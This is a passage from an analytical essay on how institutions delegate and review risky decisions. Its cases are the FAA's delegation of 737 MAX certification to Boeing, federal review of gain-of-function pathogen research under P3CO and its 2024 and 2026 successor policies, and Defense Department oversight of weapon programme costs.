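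Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. When the 737 MAX was under review, Boeing appointed, paid and managed its own unit of about 1,500 "authorised representatives". Boeing managers passed information from them to the FAA, partly to spare the agency's experts too many questions. The FAA can remove a representative who performs badly, but it rarely does so. The agency took more than three years to reach a decision about one engineer, appointed under the older system, whose work had worried it since 1997.

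The FAA (2026) calls Boeing's unit "an independent group within the company". This overstates the unit's independence by the engineers' definition that NASA uses, because Boeing controls the unit's money and supervises its members.

### MCAS and what the FAA did not learn

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

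The FAA at first retained the safety documents for MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing's unit, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA commissioned this review after the crashes, and the House committee quotes it at length. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed, so that the aircraft would handle acceptably near a stall. It did not then reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. The earlier assessment therefore covered a less powerful system than the one airlines received.

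Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing's own senior approver was not much better informed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice, which left the real authority over the redesign with the people who understood it.

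Some of Boeing's authorised representatives did know about the problems:

| Year | What representatives knew or did | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim | Used the name MCAS internally |
| 2015 | One asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Delivered aircraft on which MCAS relied on one sensor |
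| 2015–2018 | At least four knew that a test pilot had taken over 10 seconds to react to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test, and had found the result "catastrophic" | Recorded the result in at least six internal documents |
| 2016 | One questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Found no breach of requirements and made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | One agreed to postpone repairing a faulty sensor warning until 2020 | Continued to deliver aircraft with the fault |

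The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Often no rule required them to. This was true even of the simulator test, although federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they are right, a representative could follow every rule and still not tell the regulator about a deadly fault.

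The 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS affected whether the system was referred for closer review. According to the minutes of the meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX. A Boeing lawyer later wrote that the meeting had simply kept the name MCAS, but he did not mention the plan to describe the system differently to outsiders. Like the NASA managers who did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, Boeing could influence how closely others examined a problem by choosing what to call it.

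The committee thought FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. That is plausible, but the FAA has missed faults in work it did review. In 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries on two aircraft caught fire. Accident investigators found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment, and that the FAA had not noticed the omission in its review.

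### Pressure on the representatives

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee says in one place that the 39% had experienced undue pressure and in another, more weakly, that they had perceived potential undue pressure. The percentages cover only those who replied, so they do not show how common the problem was among all the representatives. Even a much rarer problem would be serious, because a fault can stay hidden if the one person who knows about it is afraid to speak. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

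An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. Earlier FAA investigations had found Boeing employees arguing for the company when they were supposed to represent the agency. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 required the two most senior people in Boeing's unit to stop advocating for the company. Yet by that November, the FAA had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification tasks to the unit.

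### FAA managers who overruled their engineers

Keeping more decisions inside the FAA would not necessarily have made them safer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The experts thought the designs were potentially unsafe and did not comply with FAA rules.

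The two cases count against the idea that a decision becomes safer as it moves up an organisation, but neither proves that the managers were wrong. Technical experts can be too cautious, and the committee traced both 737 MAX crashes to MCAS, not to the rudder cables. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

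A survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff suggests that such disputes were part of a wider problem. The non-profit MITRE Corporation ran it from October 2019 to February 2020. Only 1,814 of the 7,147 staff replied (25%), and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 43% did not think the FAA delegated certification work appropriately. That group would make up about 11% of all staff even if everyone who did not reply disagreed with them. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

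The same survey found that 71% believed their immediate manager supported safety, but many thought senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. One employee said companies keep "going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Another complained that managers did not explain why they had rejected experts' recommendations. By contrast, when NASA's Administrator overruled his safety chief and chief engineer in 2006, they recorded their objections and he explained his decision publicly.

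If a company can appeal a refusal but nobody appeals an approval, a chain of command works like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. Senior managers can then rescue good designs that the experts refused, but they can also let through bad ones. Stopping more bad designs would require either giving the experts a veto or sending some of their approvals to senior managers as well.

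### Could the FAA do the work itself?

Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA does not have enough people to replace Boeing's representatives. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, counts roughly 400 FAA certification engineers, compared with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. Much of the expertise is also at Boeing, as NASA found with Starliner. If the FAA checked every finding itself, it would probably cause long delays and give the most dangerous items less attention.

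The FAA's staff shortage is a good reason to delegate routine findings, but it also makes it hard to supervise the people who make them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 employees, or one for every 33 to 36 Boeing employees acting for the agency. Only about 24 were engineers. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of company units often turned up minor issues such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing its staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. Their warning was sound, although they had an interest in keeping work inside the agency.

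Because the FAA has so few engineers, its greatest need is to choose well which items to keep for its own review. MCAS was a single system, and reviewing its safety documents would have occupied only a few engineers. The FAA would also have needed to know about the redesign. Requiring representatives to report safety concerns directly to the agency would have taken far less effort than repeating their work.

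Aviation's safety record is a stronger defence of delegation. In 2018 the FAA said that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, counted one passenger death in ten years, over about 90 million flights. A system that delegated thousands of findings to biased or careless people would be unlikely to achieve this, unless other safeguards caught nearly all of their mistakes.

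But Elwell was speaking in May 2019, after both crashes. He left their 346 deaths out of his count because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too, so it is hard to know what the record would be without delegation. A system can also have a good average record while handling familiar parts well and new ones badly, as happened with MCAS.

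### Powers withdrawn and returned

Congress changed some of the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* gives the FAA a say in appointments that Boeing used to make alone. It applies to people whom aircraft designers have selected for their units since January 2022. The FAA's *National Policy Regarding Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference With Unit Members* proposes rules against company interference and also covers communication between unit members and the agency. However, *49 U.S.C. § 44736* still defines a unit as people who work "under the supervision of an ODA holder", meaning the company.

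In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. Withdrawing this power made sense for the 787, but it would not have stopped MCAS, which was part of the 737 MAX's approved design.

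FAA officials tried to give Boeing back the power to issue airworthiness certificates in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight, which ended the attempt. The aircraft was a nearly new 737 MAX, so the FAA, not Boeing, had issued its airworthiness certificate at the end of production, without catching the fault.

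The FAA (2025) returned part of the power on 29 September 2025, when Boeing and the agency began issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA said it had seen comparable production quality findings over eight months, whichever of them issued the certificates. This was much better evidence than three inspections, because aircraft from the same factories went to both sets of inspectors. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement, and Boeing's staff presumably knew that the agency was comparing their work with its own, so they may be less careful now that the comparison has ended.

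The FAA says it will continue its audits and inspections and look for problems earlier in production, when missing bolts or misaligned parts are easier to see. Boeing still cannot approve new designs such as the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 by itself. However, *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, reports that a new FAA order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of company units, because managing organisations "is more efficient for the FAA". It probably is, but at Boeing part of that efficiency came from FAA specialists hearing less from the people who did the checking.

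## Research on enhanced pathogens: a funding agency that chose what was reviewed

In American research on dangerous viruses, the agency that funded the experiments chose which ones its parent department would review. This differs from the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, in which the higher body decides which of its own tasks to delegate.

Some experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn how a pandemic might begin. They are one kind of "gain-of-function" research, a broad term for work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Two studies published in 2012 caused alarm because they produced bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding work expected to strengthen influenza viruses or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, and began writing new rules,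 issued in 2017 as Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). In this field, the high-risk release is the start of an experiment, because an escaped virus could reach people anywhere.

### How a project reached the review group

P3CO covered research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Most of the relevant money came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It was "enhanced" if it was made by increasing a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and the framework also excluded surveillance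 and vaccine production.

A proposal went through five steps:

1. A scientist applied for a grant, and expert reviewers judged the scientific merit.
2. If NIAID was considering paying for the project, its staff and then a NIAID committee decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen.
3. If so, NIAID referred the project to an HHS review group that was supposed to include experts in biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health.
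4. The group applied eight criteria, such as whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. If a project failed any of them, the group was to recommend against funding it.
5. NIAID decided whether to fund the project and on what conditions.

NIAID therefore decided both which proposals the group reviewed and which to fund. The group could only make recommendations, because the National Security Council had determined that only the funding agency could award money.

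Applicants could also avoid the group's review. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), NIAID's committee could give them the option of changing or removing the part of the work that needed departmental review, or of submitting a new proposal.

### Four referrals

The review group examined four projects in all, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a record from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews.

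| Referred | Subject | Group's recommendation, according to ASPR | NIAID's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funded, with the changes as conditions |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded, with the changes as conditions |
| 2019 | Part of a larger influenza programme | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the work without enhanced pathogens |
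| 2024 | Not published | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

Accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reported that the group found it acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH then funded a revised version without the enhanced pathogens. Either way, the riskiest work did not go ahead. If GAO's account is right, NIH was more cautious than its reviewers.

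The group could only advise, but it had a lot of influence over the cases it saw. It either rejected each project or asked for changes, and NIAID never funded work that the group had opposed. This record may also be a sign that NIAID referred too few projects. If NIAID had been sending borderline cases, the group would probably have cleared some of them unchanged, though four cases are too few to be sure.

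Better reviewers could have done little to make up for a shortage of referrals. Suppose scientists propose 20 projects that nobody should fund, the funder refers four of them to the review group, and the group stops 90% of the bad projects it sees. The group then stops 3.6 on average. A group that made no mistakes would stop four. If the funder referred 12 of the 20, the original group would stop 10.8 on average.

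The arrangement may have been even weaker than this suggests. The group saw only projects that NIAID had already recognised as dangerous, so if NIAID wrongly decided that a project fell outside the definition, the group had no chance to correct the mistake.

### What the auditors and the advisory board found in 2023

GAO's main criticism in January 2023 was that HHS had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, while others could take it to mean certain. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that the wording was subjective. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance on how to apply them. In it, NIAID told staff to refer projects when in doubt. This counts in NIAID's favour, but a funder's internal guidance is a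 weak safeguard because the funder can change it.

The auditors could not tell whether the review group was competent because HHS did not disclose the members' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, which is a good reason to withhold names but not the members' fields of expertise. GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and publish more about the reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and it had not carried out either of them by December 2025.

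The government had also asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to evaluate the rules. NSABB (2023) shared GAO's concern about how little anyone could learn about the review group. The board recommended widening the definition to cover work expected to turn any pathogen into a likely pandemic threat, whatever the pathogen was like beforehand. It also recommended ending the automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a quick review process for urgent projects. Under its proposal, researchers and their institutions would look for risky work first, so the funder would no longer be solely responsible for identifying it.

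### Did few projects meet the definition?

NIAID may have referred so few projects because there were few to refer. The definition was narrow, and most research on dangerous microbes does not try to make them more dangerous. When the government paused funding for some research in 2014, NIH found only 21 projects with experiments that the pause covered. CDC and the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they had funded no research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the microbes and toxins on a federal watch list, but that list was drawn up for a different policy. Comparing the four referrals with those hundreds would make NIAID look far more negligent than the evidence shows.

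Scientists may also have stopped proposing such work once they expected trouble, and NIAID's committee could have had the dangerous part of a project removed before anyone counted the project as a referral. Both would make oversight look weaker in the referral figures than it actually was.

However, "few projects met the definition" was NIAID's own conclusion, so it doesn't show whether NIAID applied the definition well. The best-known disputed case is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit research group, for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH officials told GAO that the project fell outside P3CO because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people, and because they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. NIH had still seen some risk. In 2016, after a progress report in the grant's second year, it added a condition that certain work must stop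 if the altered viruses grew more than a set amount. P3CO did not yet exist, so NIH was not evading the review group, but it did recognise a hazard and deal with it alone.

NIH's first reason also shows a flaw in the definition, which depended on what a virus was already likely to do in people. For a newly discovered virus, there may be no evidence either way, so the less anyone knew about a virus, the easier it was to conclude that no review was necessary. Under the advisory board's wider definition, that reason alone would not have been enough to exempt the research from review.

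GAO found that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every relevant project, not that NIAID had hidden any. The rival explanation is plausible, and I expect it accounts for much of the low count. To test it, someone outside NIAID would need to read a sample of the proposals that its committee considered but did not refer.

### Would broader review delay useful work?

Many scientists worry that broad central review would slow the research that protects people from outbreaks. CDC's experience during the COVID-19 pandemic supports this concern. The agency runs a separate programme that licenses laboratories to handle listed pathogens, and chose not to list the virus that causes COVID-19. Listing it would have required a report each time a laboratory identified the virus in a patient's sample, and would have confined some vaccine and drug research to registered laboratories. CDC could waive such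 rules for at most 60 days, but the pandemic lasted for years.

The first two P3CO projects also waited a long time. NIAID had funded both in 2013, the pause stopped the relevant experiments in 2014, and NIAID released the money for those experiments only in 2019. Most of the delay came from the years without any rules, before the review group received the projects in 2018. The researchers could use their funding for other work in the meantime.

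How much such delays matter depends on what the research achieves. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun in August 2026 that knowledge from gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, replied that they had confused gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of dangerous research that had led to a test, drug or vaccine. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such work. Seven of the eight experts whom GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Seven also agreed that it carried safety and security risks.

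The objection is strong against reviewing all virology but much weaker against reviewing a few dozen projects a year. Surveillance and vaccine teams mostly need to know quickly whether the rules apply to them. A clear definition and a firm deadline would give them that answer without leaving the decision to the funder.

### From the 2024 policy to the suspension

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that adopted much of the advisory board's approach. Researchers and their institutions would first identify risky projects, and the funding agency would check their assessments. The agency would refer the most dangerous category to its parent department for review but would still make the final decision on funding. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, so the policy had almost no time to work.

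The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. NIH suspended the projects it had identified in June 2025. The order removed the choice about whether to approve such work, but NIH still had to decide which of its projects the suspension covered.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement policy came in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that the new policy supersedes both P3CO and the 2024 policy, and that it can apply to any biological agent, not only listed ones. No agency may now fund dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy classifies work that might fall into that category as "potential" dangerous research, which an agency may fund after outside review.

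| Rules | Who identifies a project | Who refers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3CO, 2017 | Funding agency | Funding agency | Funding agency, after HHS advice |
| 2024 policy | Researcher and institution, checked by the funding agency | Funding agency | Funding agency, after departmental advice |
| Suspension, from May 2025 | Funding agency | Nobody | The executive order bars funding |
| 2026 policy | Researcher and institution, checked by the funding agency | Funding agency | Funding agency, after advice from a single government-wide body |

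Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), scientists applying for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether their work meets either definition. Their institution certifies the answer under penalty of law. The funding agency checks for anything they missed and sends research that may be dangerous to the new review body, which should respond within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can ask for a faster review in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the work is critical to national security.

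Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the decision to put responsibility on the researcher. Researchers know most about their own experiments but also have the most to lose from a delay, so this change alone could have made referral less reliable. The better safeguard is the review body's power to audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year, chosen at random. This lets reviewers look, for the first time, for cases that nobody sent them. At the full rate, a scientist who wrongly answered "no" on four proposals would have a 68% chance of at least one audit, but the body may audit fewer answers or none.

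A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties discourage concealment, but they may also lead careful scientists to report harmless work to be safe. If the review body then has too many cases to study properly, it may rely on the funding agencies' judgement, as the overloaded superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

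The body also lacks a clear veto. Under the policy, agencies can fund potentially dangerous research only after the body has reviewed it to confirm that it is not prohibited. But the body issues a "final recommendation", and the agency makes the funding decision. An agency that disagreed could presumably classify the project as permissible and fund it, though the annual report that the body must publish on its recommendations would make this harder to do quietly.

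Classification still depends on judgement. A project is classed as dangerous only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which leaves as much room for disagreement as "reasonably anticipated" did. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria. Privately funded work is also still only partly covered. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must report risky work paid for by others, but the government only encourages institutions without such funds to follow similar procedures.

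Some infectious disease experts said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The article said the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. That matches NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which gave agencies 120 days to issue their guidance and 90 days to set up the review body. The policy itself allows 180 days for the guidance, which would run into January 2027. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place, and only then can the new body consider whether the projects NIH stopped in 2025 were dangerous enough to stop.

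## Weapon programmes and federal regulations: what central review cost and changed

Four referrals were too few to show whether reviewing pathogen research improved anything. The US Defense Department and the White House have much longer records of central review. Since 1964, the Secretary of Defense's office has reviewed major weapon programmes run by the Army, Navy and Air Force. Since 1981, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has reviewed federal agencies' draft regulations for the President. A bad approval in these systems mostly wastes public money or imposes a poor rule, while a slow approval can leave soldiers without equipment or workers without protection.

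### Who may approve a weapon

A major weapon programme needs formal permission from an official, called the milestone decision authority, to enter each new phase. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) describes three such decisions, called milestones. Milestone A lets a programme start maturing its technology, milestone B full engineering development, and milestone C production. Milestone B matters most for cost because it sets the baseline, the official prediction of what each aircraft, ship or missile will cost.

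The operating unit is a programme office inside one of the military services. Its manager reports to an executive in charge of related programmes, who reports to the service's acquisition executive. An Under Secretary in the Secretary of Defense's office was above them all. In December 2014, the 78 major programmes had a total estimated cost of about $1.4 trillion. The Under Secretary made the milestone decisions for 38 of them and had delegated those decisions for the other 40, most of which were already in production.

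### Two years of documents

GAO surveyed 24 programme managers who had recently been through milestone B or C. On average, their programmes took more than two years and 5,600 staff working days to complete the required documents, which covered up to 49 requirements. Up to 56 offices at eight levels could review a single document, usually one level after another, and review took about half the total time.

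GAO also asked managers, their superiors and officials in the Secretary's office how useful the requirements were. They rated about half as highly valuable, including the acquisition strategy and the information on cost, technology and testing. They gave low ratings to items such as a plan for putting identification numbers on parts, which contractors already did. The programme managers thought review had added high value to only 10% of the documents, moderate value to 61% and less than moderate value to 29%.

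Those ratings come from a small sample that may not represent other programmes, and the people who gave them had a reason to dislike being reviewed. A manager who prepares a realistic cost estimate because reviewers will see it may later report that the reviewers added nothing. But some of the waste is hard to attribute to biased ratings. One Navy engineering plan grew from 100 pages to 243 as reviewers' staff asked for additions, although the senior official responsible had requested limited, specific information. A programme to upgrade the F-22 fighter asked to skip 17 requirements and got permission to skip two.

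The staff time cost little compared with the programmes themselves. At an assumed $1,000 a day, 5,600 days come to $5.6 million, or about 0.03% of the average programme's $18 billion. GAO could not count the reviewers' own time, but even if they spent five times as many days as the programme office, the total would stay below 0.2%. Preventing an overrun of 0.2% would therefore cover the expense. The greater losses are probably delay and managers' attention, since the people writing documents are also supposed to be supervising contractors. Only part of the two years was delay, however, because a programme can continue its current phase while it prepares for the next.

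The Defense Department agreed that it had too many reviews but found it hard to give them up. In 2013 the Under Secretary asked the military services to name programmes whose decisions he could delegate. They named 18, and by September 2014 he had delegated decisions for five.

### Congress moves the decision to the services

Congress then made delegation the normal arrangement through section 825 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016, according to *Acquisition Reform*, a set of preliminary GAO slides. For major programmes reaching milestone A after 1 October 2016, the service's acquisition executive became the decision authority unless the Secretary of Defense chose someone else, for example because a programme served several services or had exceeded its cost limits. A later act split up the Under Secretary's office, effective February 2018. According to *DOD Weapon Systems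 Acquisition*, a GAO web page, the new Under Secretary for acquisition kept decision authority over 11 major programmes, including the department's most expensive, the F-35 fighter.

This put the decision closer to the people who knew the programme. The service executive is senior to the programme office and separate from it, but still works for the service that wants the weapon and competes with the other services for money.

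GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2019) found that the department had shifted many decisions to the services, as Congress wanted, but that leaders had not fully addressed "disagreements that remain about the division of acquisition oversight responsibilities" (quoted in Bertuca, *Pentagon feels growing pains after major acquisition reforms*, 2019). Congress had also wanted early goals for cost and delivery dates, and independent assessments of technical risk. HSToday reported that no programme had yet been required to have the goals, and that the department had not settled who would do the assessments. The services had therefore gained authority over these decisions before some of the intended safeguards were working.

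The same 2016 act created a faster "middle tier" route for weapons that a service could prototype or field quickly. Nextgov's *Audit* (2019) reported that GAO found a lack of oversight for many of these programmes. A service could therefore avoid much of the usual milestone process, and central officials could not easily check how it chose programmes for this route.

GAO also reported in 2019 that cost performance had worsened, and that costs were now growing in programmes begun after an earlier round of reforms in 2010. This is weak evidence against delegation, because a programme old enough to have overrun its budget by 2019 had probably received its most important approvals before the services took over approval. The cost growth could equally be evidence that central reviewers had approved baselines that were too optimistic.

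### Did central oversight hold down costs?

The best long-run evidence comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the government. In *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, McNicol (2018) examined 156 completed programmes that had entered full development (milestone B) between 1965 and 2009. He compared the unit cost predicted at milestone B with the final unit cost, adjusting for inflation and changes in the number bought. He then grouped the programmes by the central oversight rules in force at milestone B and by how tight defence budgets were at the time.

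The second grouping, by budget climate, was necessary because budgets and rules often changed in the same decade. When money is short, a service has more reason to submit a low cost estimate to get its programme started. McNicol dated the changes in budget climate by outside events: the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, a deficit-cutting law in 1985 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He could then compare programmes under different oversight rules but similar budgets, and vice versa.

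| Fiscal year of milestone B and oversight rules | Average cost growth, tight budgets | Average cost growth, generous budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–69, first central process | 74% (16 programmes) | None |
| 1970–82, after the 1969 reforms | 37% (49) | 13% (6) |
| 1983–89, revised process | 34% (11) | 20% (29) |
| 1990–93 and 2001–09, Defense Acquisition Board | 40% (15) | 2% (11) |
| 1994–2000, lighter oversight | 31% (19) | None |

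Cost growth halved after David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, changed the rules in July 1969. But central approval had existed since 1964, so the table doesn't compare central review with none. Packard kept central approval and made it more demanding. He required programmes to reduce their technical risks before full development, a policy known as "fly before you buy". He also ended contracts that fixed the price of development and production before anyone had built the weapon.

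McNicol thought the ban on those contracts accounted for a substantial part of the improvement. When the department used similar contracts for three programmes in the 1980s, the programmes' costs grew by 57%, 70% and 123%, even though budgets were generous and central review was still in place. A service could have stopped using the contracts without anyone above it reviewing each programme.

The evidence for the rest of the improvement depends on a few extreme cases. Three of the 16 early programmes had cost growth of at least 134%, compared with two of the 94 later ones approved when budgets were tight. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If one of the three had finished slightly below the cut-off, that probability would have been about 10%. Stricter review plausibly stopped some disasters, as a hierarchy is supposed to do, but 16 early programmes are too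 few to establish this firmly.

The department changed its rules dozens of times between 1970 and 2009, but McNicol found no significant difference in average cost growth between the periods after allowing for budgets. He attributes this to the survival of Packard's main requirements through all these changes. If he is right, the result shows that adjusting central review achieved little, but not what would have happened without it.

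### When oversight was relaxed

The years from 1994 to 2000 come closest to a test of weaker review. The department cut acquisition staff in both the Secretary's office and the services' headquarters, and senior officials became more tolerant of cost growth. McNicol (2015), in *Are Changes in Acquisition Policy and Process and in Funding Climate Associated*, studied 151 programmes, some of them unfinished, and found average cost growth of 66% for those approved in that period. Average growth was 34% to 36% under earlier rules and similarly tight budgets. The difference was not significant at the strict 1% level he used.

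His later figure for the same period was only 31%, mainly because he had left out unfinished programmes. Programmes in serious trouble often take longer to finish, so counting only completed ones may make lighter oversight look better than it was. Five programmes approved in the late 1990s had very high cost growth, and four of them were still incomplete in 2016. McNicol suggested that unsuccessful experiments with contracts might explain these five cases, which would again make central review less important. Together, the two studies do not show whether relaxing oversight raised costs.

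The effect of budgets is much clearer. Programmes approved when money was tight had higher average cost growth under every set of rules that was in force during both tight and looser budgets. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) put average growth at about 30% when money was tight and 10% when it was not. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, cited the institute's work to a House committee that year, and Breaking Defense concluded that acquisition reform did not seem to make things better.

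### Why reviewers approved unrealistic estimates

Most cost growth came from unrealistic estimates that officials had approved. For 45 programmes approved when budgets were tight between 1987 and 2002, unit costs grew by 37% on average. McNicol attributed about 12 percentage points of this growth to decisions to buy a better weapon than first planned, about 21 to unrealistic baselines that budgeted too little for the weapon ordered, and at most 4 to poor management and outside events.

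Much of the 21 points was money the weapon would have cost anyway. The waste came from the delays, cuts and slower production needed to find the missing money. An earlier estimate put this waste at 2% to 8% of the baseline. Cost growth therefore exaggerates the harm from a false approval. It also leaves out the pressure on the Secretary and Congress, who may feel obliged to pay for the rest of an underfunded weapon once a service has spent years on it. McNicol argued that this effectively moves authority over the budget from elected and senior officials to the services.

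Catching bad baselines was one of the central office's main jobs, and McNicol offered several possible reasons why it failed to do so when budgets were tight. Reviewers may have had too many problems to examine at once, or the services may have fought harder against changes. Senior officials may also have knowingly accepted the risk, because the alternatives were to cancel programmes or delay new ones. In that case, better information would not have changed their decisions.

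He also argued that central reviewers are useful because of the Secretary's position, not because they know more than the services. In his view, the Secretary answers to the President and Congress for failures, usually tolerates less risk than the services, and has no favourite among competing programmes. That is a good case for giving a senior official the power to say no, but a much weaker one for having 56 offices comment on a document.

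### The changes of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the services had been making most milestone decisions for several years, and complaints about slowness continued. CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, reported that the average time and cost of fielding major weapons had grown significantly over the previous 15 years. That period included both central control and delegation, so the trend doesn't show which was worse.

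The Trump administration has since given lower-level officials more power while threatening to cancel programmes that do badly. An executive order of April 2025 told the Department of Defense to review all major programmes and consider cancelling those more than 15% over cost or behind schedule. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, since the superior steps in only after the subordinate has acted. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials in charge of groups of programmes and have more freedom to move money and to trade cost, speed and performance against one another. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law that December, put the new posts into statute.

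It is too early to judge the results of the 2016 delegation or the new executives. McNicol excluded programmes less than five years past milestone B because overruns take time to appear. By that standard, the first useful figures on the delegation are only now becoming available, and there will be none on the executives before the 2030s. Cancelling a programme late loses whatever the service has already spent, so the threat of cancellation works best if officials use it early.

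### White House review of regulations

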